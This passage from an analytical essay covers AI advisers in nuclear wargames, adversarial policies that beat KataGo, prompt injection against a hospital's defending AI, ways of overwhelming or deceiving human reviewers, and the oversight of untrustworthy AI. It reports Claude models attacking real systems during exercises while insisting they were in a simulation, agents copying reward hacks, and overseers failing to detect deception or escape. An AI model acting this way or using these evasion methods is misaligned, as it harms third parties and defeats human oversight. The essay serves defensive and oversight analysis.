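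Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. Some models that had escalated by accident tried to exploit the mistake instead of repairing the damage. In one game, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now overestimated its willingness to take risks, and that it could use this impression to keep the territory it had gained. A hotline between two governments is less useful if the side that made the mistake benefits from leaving the other in doubt.

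GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when a game had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. When the scenario set a final turn, it used them every time and won six of eight games. Whoever was losing on the final turn had lost for good, so waiting for a better chance no longer made sense. GPT-5.2 had as much time to think as before, so these results don't show that models decide badly when rushed. A real crisis can create the same pressure if one side believes that its position will soon collapse, and more time to think would not relieve that pressure.

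### What the games can't tell

The biggest gap in Payne's study is that no people played. Human players might also have used nuclear weapons in a game where nobody died and one side won. The fair comparison for the 95 percent figure would be with people playing the same game, though the figure is shocking next to the real record, in which no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared AI models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China in which neither side had nuclear options. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), describes the same result more cautiously. It says the models' answers "can be more aggressive" and shift when the scenario changes.

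The design of Payne's game also encouraged escalation. The instructions described one of the leaders as willing to take risks, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Accidents always made a move more aggressive. Each pair of models played each scenario only once. Because the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, Payne can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. He adds that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and that the games are more useful for studying how the models reason.

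Jensen and colleagues tested eight models with a much simpler method and far more data. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers filled in real countries as the decision-makers. The models answered each version of each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, they recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, and was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

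Part of the gap between this result and Payne's 95 percent comes from counting games instead of choices. An average game in Payne's study had about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 32 choices. If each choice had an independent 1.9 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 46 percent of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from the models' reactions to each other, the use of different models, and Payne's more provocative scenarios.

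Inconsistency is the more troubling result for anyone considering such a model as an adviser. Only 43 percent of the escalation questions got the same answer all five times. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three of them also did so more often when the prompt included added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike. A leader who asks once, in one wording, may get advice that the same model would not give if asked again.

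### Five missiles on a screen

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker that monitored warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles, but Petrov had time to doubt it. Rodriguez notes that Petrov's orders were to pass the warning to his superiors, which would almost certainly have set off a retaliatory strike. The claim about retaliation is a guess, since his superiors might have doubted the warning too.

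Petrov reported a malfunction. He reasoned that an American surprise attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and ground radars had not confirmed the launch. Investigators later found that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as rocket flames.

Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm matter more than his nerve. The screen showed five missiles, and he knew that nobody would start a nuclear war with so few, knowledge that was not built into the software. He could also check the warning against radars, which did not share the satellites' fault. And a missile from the United States needed about half an hour to arrive, so he could take a few minutes to decide. The crew that shot down the British Tornado had far less time and little independent information.

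The odds also favoured Petrov more than he could have known. Suppose a false alarm this convincing occurs once every ten years, and a real surprise attack once every thousand. Then about 99 of every 100 such alarms are false, even if the system never misses a real attack, so it makes sense to wait for confirmation. During an acute crisis, a real attack becomes more likely, and the odds that an alarm is false are much lower.

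### What governments have promised

In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was China's first such statement, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). The agreement is not binding, but Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) describes it as useful because it made automated launch decisions seem less likely and showed that the major powers could agree on something in this area.

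Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now made some such promise, but the promises differ in what they cover. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes the Lima wording, which concerns only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". That wording would allow software to assemble all the evidence and the list of options, as long as a president made the final choice. The Trump administration promised more in May 2026, when it said it would keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions.

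A commander's choice may be worth little if algorithms generate the options and there is no time to think of others. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, an editorial from the Arms Control Association (2026), warns that commanders under pressure could face this situation. It calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. As of July 2026, the major nuclear powers had no agreed definitions and no active talks on how to put the principle into practice.

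In September, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). If the channel covers military systems, either navy could use it to tell the other that its boat had only lost its signal.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should be launched without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would cover far more than nuclear weapons. But the account comes from the American side, and neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The word "major" could also exclude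 the small, fast exchanges that might lead to a larger war.

New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments readily disavow computers that launch missiles by themselves but have made no formal commitment to forgo them. The Pentagon shows little sign of hurrying to build one. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that using AI in nuclear operations is a lower priority there than using it for planning, intelligence and office work.

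### People escalate too

Leaders have started many wars without using software. In May 2025, fighting between nuclear-armed India and Pakistan escalated within days to Indian air strikes deep inside Pakistan. The model also applies to human decisions, since angry or frightened people can answer each blow with a harder one.

Slower decisions give people a chance to change their minds. When American spy planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, most of President Kennedy's advisers first favoured bombing them. Kennedy chose a naval blockade after almost a week of discussion. That December, he said that if he had been forced to act within the first 24 hours, he would probably have chosen less prudently. But waiting was also risky, because the Soviet Union could have used that week to get more of the missiles ready.

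An AI might conceivably be calmer than a president. It doesn't get tired, and it wouldn't misread an altitude out of fear, as the crew of the Vincennes may have done. GPT-5.2's play in games without deadlines is some evidence for this. In one crisis against a copy of itself, neither side went beyond nuclear posturing in 40 turns. But its restraint disappeared when defeat became certain, and the other models had learned to exploit that restraint. Payne also suggests that fear may be part of what has kept people from using nuclear weapons, in which case an adviser without fear would lack a useful check on their use.

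### The risk of being struck first

The most serious objection to waiting is that an enemy may use the time to attack. Whether it applies depends on what a country would lose by waiting. Let q be the chance that a warning is real, W the extra loss from waiting if it is real, and F the loss from retaliating against an attack that never happened. Waiting is the better choice if

(1 − q) × F > q × W

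If 99 of 100 alarms are false, W would have to be 99 times as large as F to justify firing at once. F is the harm from an unnecessary nuclear war, so it is hard to imagine W being that large. Even if a warning has an even chance of being real, a country with missile submarines at sea can usually wait, because an attack on its land can't destroy its means of retaliating. A country whose few missiles are all in known places could lose them all by waiting, so its leaders have a much stronger reason to hurry. Making those missiles harder to destroy may do more for human control than another promise about AI.

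Waiting is more dangerous for conventional forces, since a ship that waits for a minister's approval before intercepting a missile may sink. But the ship can shoot down the missile at machine speed without adding much to an escalation, and the decision to bomb the base that launched it can often wait until somebody has asked whether the launch was deliberate.

Automation can also make it safer to wait. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, that watched for signs of a nuclear attack. If it couldn't reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe it as fundamentally defensive because it guaranteed retaliation even if the leaders were dead. Leaders with that guarantee have less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. The danger is that a fault in the system,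 or a broken communications link mistaken for a destroyed capital, could leave the decision to an isolated officer during a crisis. Some American writers want the United States to build its own version.

Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried that a government could use such a system for blackmail. They asked British members of parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on any NATO country that came to help. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when a computer would carry it out automatically. A human leader might hesitate to start a war that would also destroy Russia, and that hesitation weakens the threat. A government that wants to frighten its opponents therefore has a reason to give up the delay that would protect both sides.

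## Opponents that exploit the machine, and opponents that exploit the person

Sunlight reflecting off clouds accidentally caused the false alarm that Petrov doubted. A hostile AI can look for the conditions that make a defence fail and create them on purpose. One weakness that it can exploit repeatedly is enough to beat even a defence that is better on average.

### The beginner that beats the champion

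The clearest example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It practised against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. It could find out how each copy would play in any position but couldn't see the numbers inside its neural network. Anyone who downloads KataGo can do the same.

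The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. The researchers added a simple rule about passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games against the repaired program. A new attacker trained against the repaired program then found a different weakness.

This second attacker won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, in which KataGo examines about 4,000 positions before each move. Training the attacker took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

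The attacker begins by building a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds this group until its own stones form a closed ring, and the attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside. In one game the researchers analysed, this took more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of such a game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

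The ring itself seems to cause the mistake. In a position from a real game, Wang and colleagues broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. This didn't change who was winning or what the best move was, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Rings are rare in normal play, so KataGo had probably seen too few of them in training to learn to judge them.

The attacker is otherwise a poor player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it twice, and on a public server it ranked at about a novice's level. No single ranking fits these players, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats every professional, and a novice beats the attacker.

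Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the attacker's games and then used its method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same server, a version of KataGo that other people ran. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

### Why seeing the trap isn't enough

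Pelrine would lose to KataGo if he played ordinary Go. Even the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, needed a head start to beat it in July 2026. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second of three games, Shin started with a two-stone advantage worth about 17 points. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during his turns. He lost the first game badly and won the second by four and a half points. He then won the third, becoming the first person to win a series against such a program, according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*.

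A player who is much weaker over a whole game can still judge one kind of position correctly. People learn early that a surrounded group is in danger, whatever its shape. KataGo is better at nearly everything else, including the hundreds of decisions in a normal game where no ring forms.

That suggests putting a person beside KataGo to correct this one mistake. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, say that an amateur could avoid the blunder virtually every time, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring. But their test for whether a program is as reliable as a person assumes an all-knowing observer who decides when to hand the move to the human, and a real reviewer has no such help. An amateur who overruled KataGo whenever a move looked strange would ruin many good positions before a ring appeared.

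KataGo wouldn't ask for help at the right moment either, because it is almost certain that it is winning.

People who know about the trap can watch for rings, and Tseng and colleagues note that novices can easily be taught to defend against it. But KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before their program found it. People had watched normal games for years and had no reason to look for it.

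### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original attacker soon stopped winning, losing all 50 games at one setting. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, and the attacker's win rate recovered to 47 percent.

Tseng and colleagues retested this defence after it had run for longer, and tested two others. In one, they trained KataGo and the attacker in turn for nine rounds, so that each new attack led to a new defence. In the other, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the original type was causing the mistake. They trained a fresh attacker against each defence.

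| Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 4,000 | 97% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Ring positions added to training until May 2024 | About 65,000 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | About 65,000 | 42% |
| Different type of network | About 65,000 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one newly trained attacker won 81 percent of games when KataGo examined about 500 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it examined about 4,000. The third program was also much weaker than KataGo, though still about as good as a top professional. But every row in the table describes a form of the ring attack. For a human player, the new versions were barely different from the original and no harder to stop.

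*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined the two types of network in a hybrid program that evaluated ring positions better. Tseng and colleagues describe that program as more robust but still vulnerable.

Defenders needed little computing to learn to resist any attack they already knew. In the nine-round training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. This gives some hope that a defender who can generate enough different attacks could eventually learn to resist the important ones. But in a real conflict, the attacker can try again after the defender has finished training.

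### From Go to deployed systems

A hospital's defending AI can be attacked in more ways than a Go-playing AI, whose opponent can only place a stone or pass. It reads emails, file names and log entries, any of which an intruder may have written. A file name could contain an instruction to treat the next alarm as a test. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it works when a language model follows instructions in text that it should only be examining.

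One possible defence is a detector that searches for suspicious text. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such defences, uses an attacker that keeps rewriting its planted instructions until they get past the defence. Training the detector on those attacks makes it stronger, but the attacker then repeats the process against the new detector. The defences that held up best, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where an agent may get the details of an action rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

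At the hospital, such a restriction might require the AI to get any address it blocks from the network's own traffic records, never from an email. No email, however persuasive, could then get the AI to block the pharmacy. The rule might not stop a message that persuades the AI to do nothing, so the AI could still miss attacks. *AutoDojo* reports results without repeated runs, so it is better evidence that adaptive attacks can succeed than of how often they do.

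Training against a changing attacker can also help. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training one language model to plant instructions while another learns to resist them. The defender's resistance rose fairly steadily on tests outside its training. Attackers trained alone against fixed defenders tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks that worked less well against other models. This is encouraging, but the nine-round Go defence also beat every attacker it had faced, so the harder test is to train a new attacker against the finished defender.

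An intruder can also manipulate what the AI learns. Suppose the hospital's AI updates its baseline for normal activity each week. An intruder with access to one computer could copy a few harmless files every night and slowly increase the number, so that a large theft a month later would look routine. An analyst who saw only that night's activity would miss it too. Comparing that night's activity with records from before the break-in would reveal the change, and software could do that as easily as a person.

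ARI wants the US Congress to require suppliers of military AI to document a system's training data and known failure modes before the Pentagon buys it. That would help with weaknesses someone has already found. But a supplier in 2021 could have honestly filled in such a form for KataGo without mentioning its weakness against rings of stones, because nobody had found it yet.

A weakness matters more when many organisations run the same model. A phrase that gets an intruder past the AI at one hospital will probably work at every hospital with the same AI and settings. Having a second copy of the AI check the first adds little, because the copy will tend to make the same mistake when given the same evidence.

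Separately built systems can share a weakness. The program that Wang and colleagues trained only against KataGo also won 6 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. People using the ring method by hand have beaten both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the shared cause, because changing the type of network didn't remove the problem.

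### Two checkers that each miss 10 percent

Suppose the hospital's AI and its analyst each miss 10 percent of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, the analyst catches nine out of ten attacks that the AI misses, and 1 percent get past both. If they miss the same attacks, the analyst catches none of the ones the AI misses, and 10 percent get through. Each checker's miss rate is the same in both cases, so the hospital can't learn which case it is in by testing them separately.

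An attacker can raise the hospital's miss rate above 1 percent in several ways. One is to control what the analyst sees. If the analyst relies entirely on the AI's summary half the time, the analyst also misses half of the attacks the AI misses. The analyst misses a tenth of the other half, so 5.5 percent of all attacks get through.

Attackers can also exploit timing. Suppose both checkers miss 5 percent of attacks in normal conditions but 30 percent during the busiest fifth of the week, when the network is noisy and the analyst is overworked. Each misses 10 percent on average. An attacker who strikes only in the busy periods gets past both 9 percent of the time, even if their mistakes are independent within those periods.

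An attacker with a copy of the AI can also test attacks on it beforehand and use only the ones the AI misses. The analyst may be as independent as before, but is now the only working check against those attacks.

| Situation | AI misses | Analyst misses, of those | Gets past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Analyst relies on the AI's summary half the time | 10% | 55% | 5.5% |
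| Attacks only in busy periods | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Identical mistakes | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Attacker rehearses against the AI | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Attacker rehearses, and analyst relies on the summary half the time | 100% | 55% | 55% |

The last row is far worse than the apparent limit of 10 percent. That limit held only while the attacker's methods were a fair sample of all possible attacks. An attacker who finds one method that gets past both checkers can keep using it until somebody notices.

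The fifth row also shows the value of an independent person. Without the analyst, the rehearsed attack would succeed every time.

### Attacking the reviewer

Researchers who study attacks on AI have paid little attention to the people working with it. *Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) found that only nine of 9,275 listed papers on adversarial attacks dealt seriously with human factors. The automated filters used in the search may have missed some, and the list doesn't cover the separate research on fraud and phishing. Still, the count suggests that most tests of an AI's robustness provide little evidence of how well the AI and its reviewer would resist an attack together.

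The simplest way to attack a reviewer is to create too much work. Suppose an analyst needs five minutes to check an alert properly, so can check 96 in an eight-hour shift, and normally gets 60. An intruder who sets off 900 false alerts raises the total to 960. If the analyst still spends five minutes on each alert and picks them at random, the alert for the real intrusion has a one-in-ten chance of being checked. Looking at every alert would leave 30 seconds for each.

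The hospital also has to decide what happens to requests that nobody reaches. If they expire, the flood keeps the AI from disconnecting the intruder. If the AI goes ahead after ten minutes without an answer, the intruder can imitate attacks on the medication server and get the AI to shut that server down.

Flooding has a drawback for the attacker, since 900 extra alerts are a clear sign that something is wrong. A spy who wants to stay for months would probably avoid it. Software can also group alerts that seem to have the same cause, so that the analyst makes one decision about 400 of them. The attacker would then try to make the real alert look like part of that group.

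Imitating a colleague is a less conspicuous way to exploit a person. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected fraud, but was reassured by a video call with what looked like the CFO and other colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake, and the employee transferred about $25 million to the criminals.

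The employee doubted the first message and accepted it only after more evidence, as a good reviewer should, but the attackers had supplied that evidence too. The hospital's analyst could make the same mistake if someone who sounded like a ward nurse phoned to say that a surgical team needed the server for another hour. Phone calls make the analyst useful, but they also let an attacker deceive the analyst without deceiving the AI. Calling the ward back on a number from the hospital's directory would make this deception much harder.

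An intruder can also manipulate written evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, disguised some of their commands. If the analyst and the AI rely on logs from a computer that the intruder controls, one forged entry can mislead both. A copy of the logs that the computer can add to but not change would at least preserve the entries made before the break-in.

Timing may matter as much as deception. Attackers already favour the small hours, when a tired analyst may be working alone. They could also strike after a long run of good results, when people have relaxed their checks. Fan and colleagues argue that a single error at that point can do more damage than frequent errors from the start. In their simulations, attacking more often did not always work better, because visible mistakes made the simulated users stop relying on the AI. Well-timed attacks had more influence with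 fewer changes to the AI's inputs. No real people took part, so the result depends on how well the model of human trust matches real reviewers.

Fan and colleagues describe this loss of trust as a limit on the attacker, who can't influence a decision through an AI that nobody follows. But when the AI is defending a system, the attacker may want staff to lose trust in it. An intruder could trigger a week of embarrassing false alarms, such as locked accounts during ward rounds, until the staff start rejecting the AI's requests or switch it off, and then begin the real attack. The first method lowers the analyst's catch rate by encouraging automation bias, while this one raises the false override rate. A hospital that trains its staff only to be more sceptical of the AI would make the second method easier.

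### A second AI or a person

If a second checker is useful because it makes different mistakes, it doesn't have to be human. Another AI can examine an alert in seconds, doesn't get tired, and can check 960 alerts as carefully as 60. Once people know about an attack, even a simple program may be enough. The rule about passing completely defeated KataGo's first attacker, and a program that warned about rings running out of empty points would be faster than any amateur watching the board.

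AIs from different suppliers can still make the same mistakes, as the Go programs show. Giving them different evidence would probably help more. One AI could examine network traffic while another, which never reads the same emails or logs, compares each large transfer with the backup schedule. An intruder would then have to get past checks on two sources of information. The hospital could also give an AI the list of planned operations, so that nobody had to phone the ward about those. The analyst would still be better placed to find out about things nobody had recorded, such as an emergency operation that began ten minutes earlier.

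Attacks on people are also harder to practice. An attacker can try an idea on a downloaded model a million times in private, but every attempt to fool the hospital's analyst risks exposing the attack. This protection is limited, because people share weaknesses too. Criminals can test versions of a message on thousands of employees elsewhere and use the one that works best.

A human check therefore helps most when the attack is unfamiliar, there are a few minutes to spare, and the person has a source of information that the attacker doesn't control. A second AI with separate evidence is better for familiar attacks and for anything that arrives in large numbers. If an attack is unfamiliar and very fast, neither may work, and limits on what any single account or machine can reach will matter more.

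The hospital can measure how much a second checker adds by giving both checkers the same 100 planted attacks. If each misses ten and only one attack gets past both, the second checker catches nine of the ten that the first missed. If eight get past both, it catches only two. The hospital should then repeat the test with attacks that a skilled team has refined until the first checker misses them all, because a capable opponent will do the same.

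## When the defending AI may not be trustworthy

So far we have assumed that the hospital's AI is always trying to protect the hospital, even when it makes mistakes or falls for tricks. That assumption may not be safe, because an AI system might pursue its own aim, or pursue its assigned task so single-mindedly that it does things its owners would never allow.

Let p be the chance that a given action goes against the owners' wishes in this way, and q the chance that a person notices in time to stop it. H is the harm if nobody stops it, and C is the average cost of checking an action, including delays and wrong refusals. The check pays if

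p × q × H > C

Suppose p is 0.1 percent, H is 10,000 and C is 3. The check is then worth doing only if the reviewer notices more than 30 percent of these actions. Noticing half of them prevents an average of 5 units of harm per action, which is more than C, while noticing 20 percent prevents only 2.

A person can therefore be worth keeping even if they never improve one of the machine's ordinary decisions, just as centaurs eventually stopped improving on chess engines. But the case for keeping them depends on q, which may fall as AI systems surpass the people who review them. More capable systems can also do more damage, which strengthens the case. If H rose to 100,000, a reviewer would be worth keeping if they noticed just over 3 percent of the harmful actions.

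An AI deliberately working against its owners could wait until the reviewer was busy or the action was too complicated to follow. A hospital that measured q on typical actions would then overestimate q.

### Seven runs on the real internet

Some of the best evidence on p comes from Anthropic's investigation of its own models. In September 2026 the company published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The incidents involved seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

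In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. When researchers re-ran the model with stronger hints that the targets were real, it mostly carried on, and stopped only when they made the evidence unmistakable.

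An unreleased research model also wrongly concluded, through its own reasoning, that it was on a copy of the internet. It eventually recognised that a target was real and stopped its attack, but this may have been luck. When Anthropic re-ran the model from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5 percent of the time.

Claude Opus 4.7 identified the company it was attacking as real, but treated it as part of the exercise because its name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible, then tried to abandon it eight times. The command for giving up didn't work, so the model looked elsewhere and broke into a third party's machine.

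Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond their exercises or tried to hide what they did. It attributes the incidents to recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let the model continue. The models were still not aligned, and the owners of the systems they broke into suffered the same harm as if the models had betrayed their operators deliberately.

These incidents don't give a single value for p. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. The company's original search covered 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. Six of the seven runs were among them, a rate of about 0.004 percent. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about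 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time.

With the same H and C as before, a p of 0.004 percent would make the check a waste even if the reviewer noticed every harmful action. At 30 percent, the check would be worthwhile even if the reviewer noticed only one in a thousand. Its value to the hospital therefore depends on how often the AI will meet the kind of situation that brings out the behaviour. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A defending AI's work falls somewhere between ordinary use and carrying out a cyberattack, since it isn't supposed to attack anyone but handles stolen passwords and hostile code. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions without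 any configuration mistake, in a UK government test where the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Owners can also lower p directly. None of the exercises included instructions about which systems the models were allowed to attack. In re-runs of one point in the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company 69 percent of the time. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to 23 percent, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Writing such an instruction takes far less work than reviewing every action, although Mythos 5's ability to explain away evidence suggests that instructions won't always be enough.

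### Cheating that spreads

A hospital might run dozens of AI agents that read one another's work, and their failures may not be independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agent could submit honest code and fail, report the fault, or break the rules by writing code just to pass the test.

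In the main experiments, 4 percent of agents cheated when the shared record contained only honest work, and 94 percent cheated when it showed that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the result. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbours, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

Catching the cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record then cheated too. If an analyst refuses a reckless action by one of the hospital's agents, other agents may still copy it from the log. The hospital would have to keep the refused action out of what those agents read, or add a warning. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after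 one warning and 2 after two warnings. Once the system had accepted a cheat, though, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

If misbehavior spreads between agents, the analyst can face much more of it. Suppose 100 agents share a record and each has a 0.1 percent chance of starting to misbehave. The chance that at least one does is about 10 percent. If 94 percent of the others then follow, the average chance that an agent misbehaves rises from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent. The failures also arrive together, so the analyst would see nothing wrong on most days and then face dozens of bad requests at once.

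That is close to a worst case. The figures come from small cheats on programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a rival from OpenAI.

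It is also unclear how much spreading matters outside experiments. The agents that broke into Hugging Face shared methods on a message board, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### Can a weaker overseer notice?

If people can't follow what a strong AI is doing, they can use a trusted, weaker AI to check it. They can also build a chain, in which the trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The chain works only if every check succeeds, so if each of five checks succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds 59 percent of the time.

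In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated how well a chain of overseers works by having language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it. They measured each model's general ability with Elo ratings based on which of two models' answers people preferred. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model rated 400 points above the first overseer, using the number of links that gave the best odds. A 400-point gap means people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven.

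The last column below shows the harm prevented per action if we use each success rate as q in the example, where checking costs 3.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% | 1.35 |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | 5.17 |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful feature hidden in a program | 10.0% | 1.00 |
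| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-playing game | 9.4% | 0.94 |

Only debate meets the threshold, and it does so for a bad reason. A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. An analyst who approved the AI's actions by coin toss would stop half of the harmful ones but also block half of the good ones. If each wrong refusal did 10 units of harm, these refusals would add about 5 to C and cancel the benefit.

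The estimates are rough. Engels and colleagues instructed the models to deceive, which may not resemble real misbehaviour, and success in a game is not quite the same as noticing a harmful action. The overseers were AI models from early 2025 or before, and many of the hidden features that fooled them would have been obvious to a person. Some results were encouraging. In Mafia, models improved faster at detecting deception than at deceiving. In debate and the wargames, more capable overseers did better, while more capable opponents gained little. A hospital that updated its checking AI whenever it updated its defending AI would therefore have better odds than the table suggests.

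People may find it harder still, because they start by expecting the AI to be right. Recchia and colleagues argue that a reviewer may reasonably assume nobody would pay for a review of an incompetent system, and then give too much weight to whatever confirms that assumption. They add that people most want help from AI where their own judgement is unreliable, but need reliable judgement to know whether the help is any good.

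Even a perfectly logical reviewer would face a version of this problem. Suppose a warning sign accompanies half of an AI's harmful actions and 1 percent of its innocent ones. If p is 0.1 percent, an action that shows the sign is still about 95 percent likely to be innocent. But allowing it would cause about 480 units of harm on average, so the reviewer should almost certainly refuse it. A reviewer who does this will refuse about 20 innocent actions for every harmful one, and few organisations reward people for being wrong that often.

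The reviewers of the Claude incidents had complete transcripts and no attacker to keep up with, and they still changed their minds. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had said they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said. Monitoring software can't be counted on to avoid this mistake, because an AI's account of its own actions can mislead it too.

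However, stopping Mythos 5 did not require knowing what it believed. A person asked to approve uploading a malicious package to a public library would probably have refused within seconds. Reviewers can keep q higher by judging whether an action is permitted than by judging the AI's motives. This works less well when the harmful step looks like thousands of harmless ones.

AI can also make people better reviewers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the software bugs behind past failures of the company's chatbot website. Its engineers had missed all of those bugs. If similar help raised the analyst's q from 20 to 40 percent, the check would prevent 4 units of harm, making it worthwhile if the downside of the help was less than 1 unit. But those bugs were accidental, and a checking AI built on the same model as the defending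 AI might be inclined to excuse the same reckless actions.

### How a safeguard that both sides want can vanish

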